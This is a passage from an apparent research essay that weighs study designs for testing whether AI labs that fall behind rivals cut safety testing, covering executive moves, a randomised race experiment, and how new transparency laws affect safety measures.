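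Adding managers to the equation raised the share of the variation it explained by more than four percentage points on average, and by about 11 points for the number of acquisitions. If a manager's first firm had 1 per cent more debt than expected, the manager's second firm tended to have about half a per cent more than expected. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* used the same approach and found that managers also affect how exposed a firm is to swings in the economy. The effect was stronger where managers had more influence, so founders who control their labs might matter a great deal.

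For AI labs, the design would compare an executive's decisions at a leading lab with her decisions at a trailing one. This works only if other differences between the labs have little effect on those decisions, or if there is enough data on each lab under other managers to estimate those effects. If she acts the same way at both labs, her position in the race probably has little effect on her. If she acts differently, the cause could be the new lab's position, its owner or its customers. The design is therefore better for measuring how much caution depends on the person in charge, which is the confound, than for measuring the effect of being behind.

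The most likely problem with attributing a lab's behavior to its executives is that labs choose them for a reason. A lab losing ground may hire somebody bold to catch up, and the newcomer will then look like the cause of a change the owners already wanted. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that firms don't hire managers at random and that their study can't estimate a causal effect. They did check the timing by pretending that each manager had arrived three years early, and almost none of the policy changes showed up before the real arrival. This check can't be run at xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek for managers who joined before 2026, because all three labs started in 2023.

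There are also hardly any cases. Dario Amodei spent more than three years at OpenAI before founding Anthropic, but he wasn't OpenAI's chief executive. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, ran the start-up Inflection and now leads AI work at Microsoft, but he was at Inflection for only about two years. Safety researchers move more often than executives. They don't decide on releases, but one who has worked at two labs could describe how each reacted to an alarming test result, if her contract allows.

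### Trailing labs with different owners

Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and Mistral all trail the leading labs. Comparing them with one another keeps position roughly the same while governance varies. This can show whether trailing labs behave alike, but it can't measure the effect of being behind, because all four are behind.

An October 2025 list of developers with safety frameworks, compiled by Williams and colleagues, includes Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver, G42, Magic and Shanghai AI Lab, but not Mistral. So being behind doesn't prevent a developer from writing a framework, though it could still affect how closely the developer follows one.

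The design assumes that the labs are equally far behind and equally eager to catch up, and the second assumption is probably false. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and Amazon owns part of Anthropic. Both sell the leaders' models through their cloud services, so they can make money from AI even if their own models never catch up. Mistral has no such source of income. If Microsoft turned out to be more careful than Mistral, the reason might be that Microsoft is less eager to catch up.

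The AI Safety Index doesn't grade Amazon or Microsoft, but SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' published frameworks, could supply part of the comparison. Running the same attacks on every company's models would be better, because Amazon and Microsoft have large legal departments that can write good documents regardless of what their engineers do.

### A race with positions drawn by lot

In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the players' own moves determined who was behind. A new experiment could assign positions at random and recruit people who work at AI labs.

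Suppose each participant runs an imaginary lab for eight quarters. Every quarter she divides her staff between research and testing, and at some point she has to decide whether to release a model after an ambiguous safety test. A lottery assigns her to one of four groups.

| Group | Position | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far ahead throughout | With group 2, tests the neck-and-neck claim |
| 2 | Level throughout | The baseline |
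| 3 | Far behind throughout | With group 2, tests the distance claim |
| 4 | Level, then far behind after a rival's surprise launch | With group 3, tests the lost-ground claim |

The computer would control the rival and keep the gap at the assigned size, so players couldn't change groups by taking risks. Trailing players would also have to lose as much from an accident as leading players, unlike in the earlier experiment, where losers couldn't suffer a setback.

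The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. If half the level players release the model and 60 per cent of the trailing players do, researchers need about 385 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. If 70 per cent of the trailing players release it, about 90 per group are enough. Four groups of 90 people from AI labs would be hard to recruit but not impossible. Researchers would need fewer people if each person made decisions for several imaginary labs with randomly assigned positions.

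The experiment relies on people deciding in the game roughly as they would at work. They probably won't, because employees can guess what the researchers are looking for and know how a reckless answer would look. Those who volunteer may also care more about safety than their colleagues. Researchers could describe the study as one about project management and have participants decide in small teams, with one person responsible for sales and another for safety. This would be more like a company, but each team would count as one observation, so the study would need several times as many people.

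### When the law requires the safety report

Several of these designs use safety documents to measure caution, but new laws will make that harder by making some of them mandatory. New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, require large developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the report must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

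If every covered lab complies, the delay between release and report will be zero for all of them, so a careful lab and a careless one will look the same on that measure.

Comparisons that span the change are even more misleading. Suppose a leading lab has always published its reports on the day of release, while a trailing lab has taken 30 days. After the law takes effect, both publish on the day of release. The trailing lab has improved by 30 days, while the leader had no room to improve. If the trailing lab also caught up that year, an analyst could easily conclude that catching up had made it more careful.

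The laws also don't cover every lab. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small trailing lab may not publish because the law doesn't require it to, while a larger one has to.

Researchers will need measures that a lab can't satisfy by writing a document. One possible measure is whether a lab runs expensive tests that the law doesn't require. Anthropic ran controlled trials of how much Claude Opus 4.6 helped people with dangerous biology, but didn't run them for its successor, Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of such a randomised trial by OpenAI since GPT-5. Dropping a trial may be reasonable if the new model is little stronger than the old one, so this measure also has to account for how hazardous the model is.

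Meta's outside tests of Muse Spark ended before the company let its own staff use the model widely, while OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 ended after its staff had wide access. If the companies' own accounts are right, Meta, the trailing lab, was more careful on this measure.

Time with outside testers will remain a useful measure for a while, but like the reports, it may stop distinguishing between labs. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests of the gravest risks. Few of the releases since 2025 with a known testing time came near that. If labs start to give testers exactly 20 days, researchers will have to compare what the testers were allowed to see instead. Independent tests like Gray Swan's avoid the problem as long as labs don't know the questions.

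From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will see unredacted material and must say whether the developer has substantially complied with its legal duties, which mostly concern its own framework. A lab with a lax framework could therefore pass easily. The records the auditor sees may be more useful than the verdict, because they could show which tests a lab planned when training began, which ones it dropped, and whether it moved the release date after a rival's announcement.

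### Which designs are worth trying now

| Rank | Design | What it could show now | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A race with positions drawn by lot | Whether being behind changes the decisions of people who work at labs | Proof that companies decide in the same way |
| 2 | One lab before and after rivals' launches | Large cuts in testing that recur after several launches | The same tester each time, and the original release plans |
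| 3 | Trailing labs with different owners | Whether labs at a similar distance behave alike | Safety tests covering Amazon and Microsoft |
| 4 | Products in which one lab leads and trails | Whether a lab neglects the products in which it trails | Pairs of products with equal hazard |
| 5 | Outside shocks | A rough idea of how American labs reacted to R1 | A shock that leaves scrutiny, money and politics alone |
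| 6 | Executives who move | Almost nothing | Enough moves |

The experiment comes first because it is the only design in which researchers decide who is behind, and they could run it within months. It can't show how large the effect is at a real company. But if experienced staff behaved the same in all four groups, anyone who attributes a lab's recklessness to its position would have to explain how being behind could make a company desperate without making its employees desperate.

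An outside shock would provide the best comparison if a suitable one occurred, since it would involve decisions by real labs. Until then, the best way to study the labs themselves is to compare releases around rivals' launches. A lab could make that comparison far stronger by filing its testing plan and intended release date with an outside body at the start of each training run. It wouldn't have to publish either until after the release, so its rivals would learn nothing useful.
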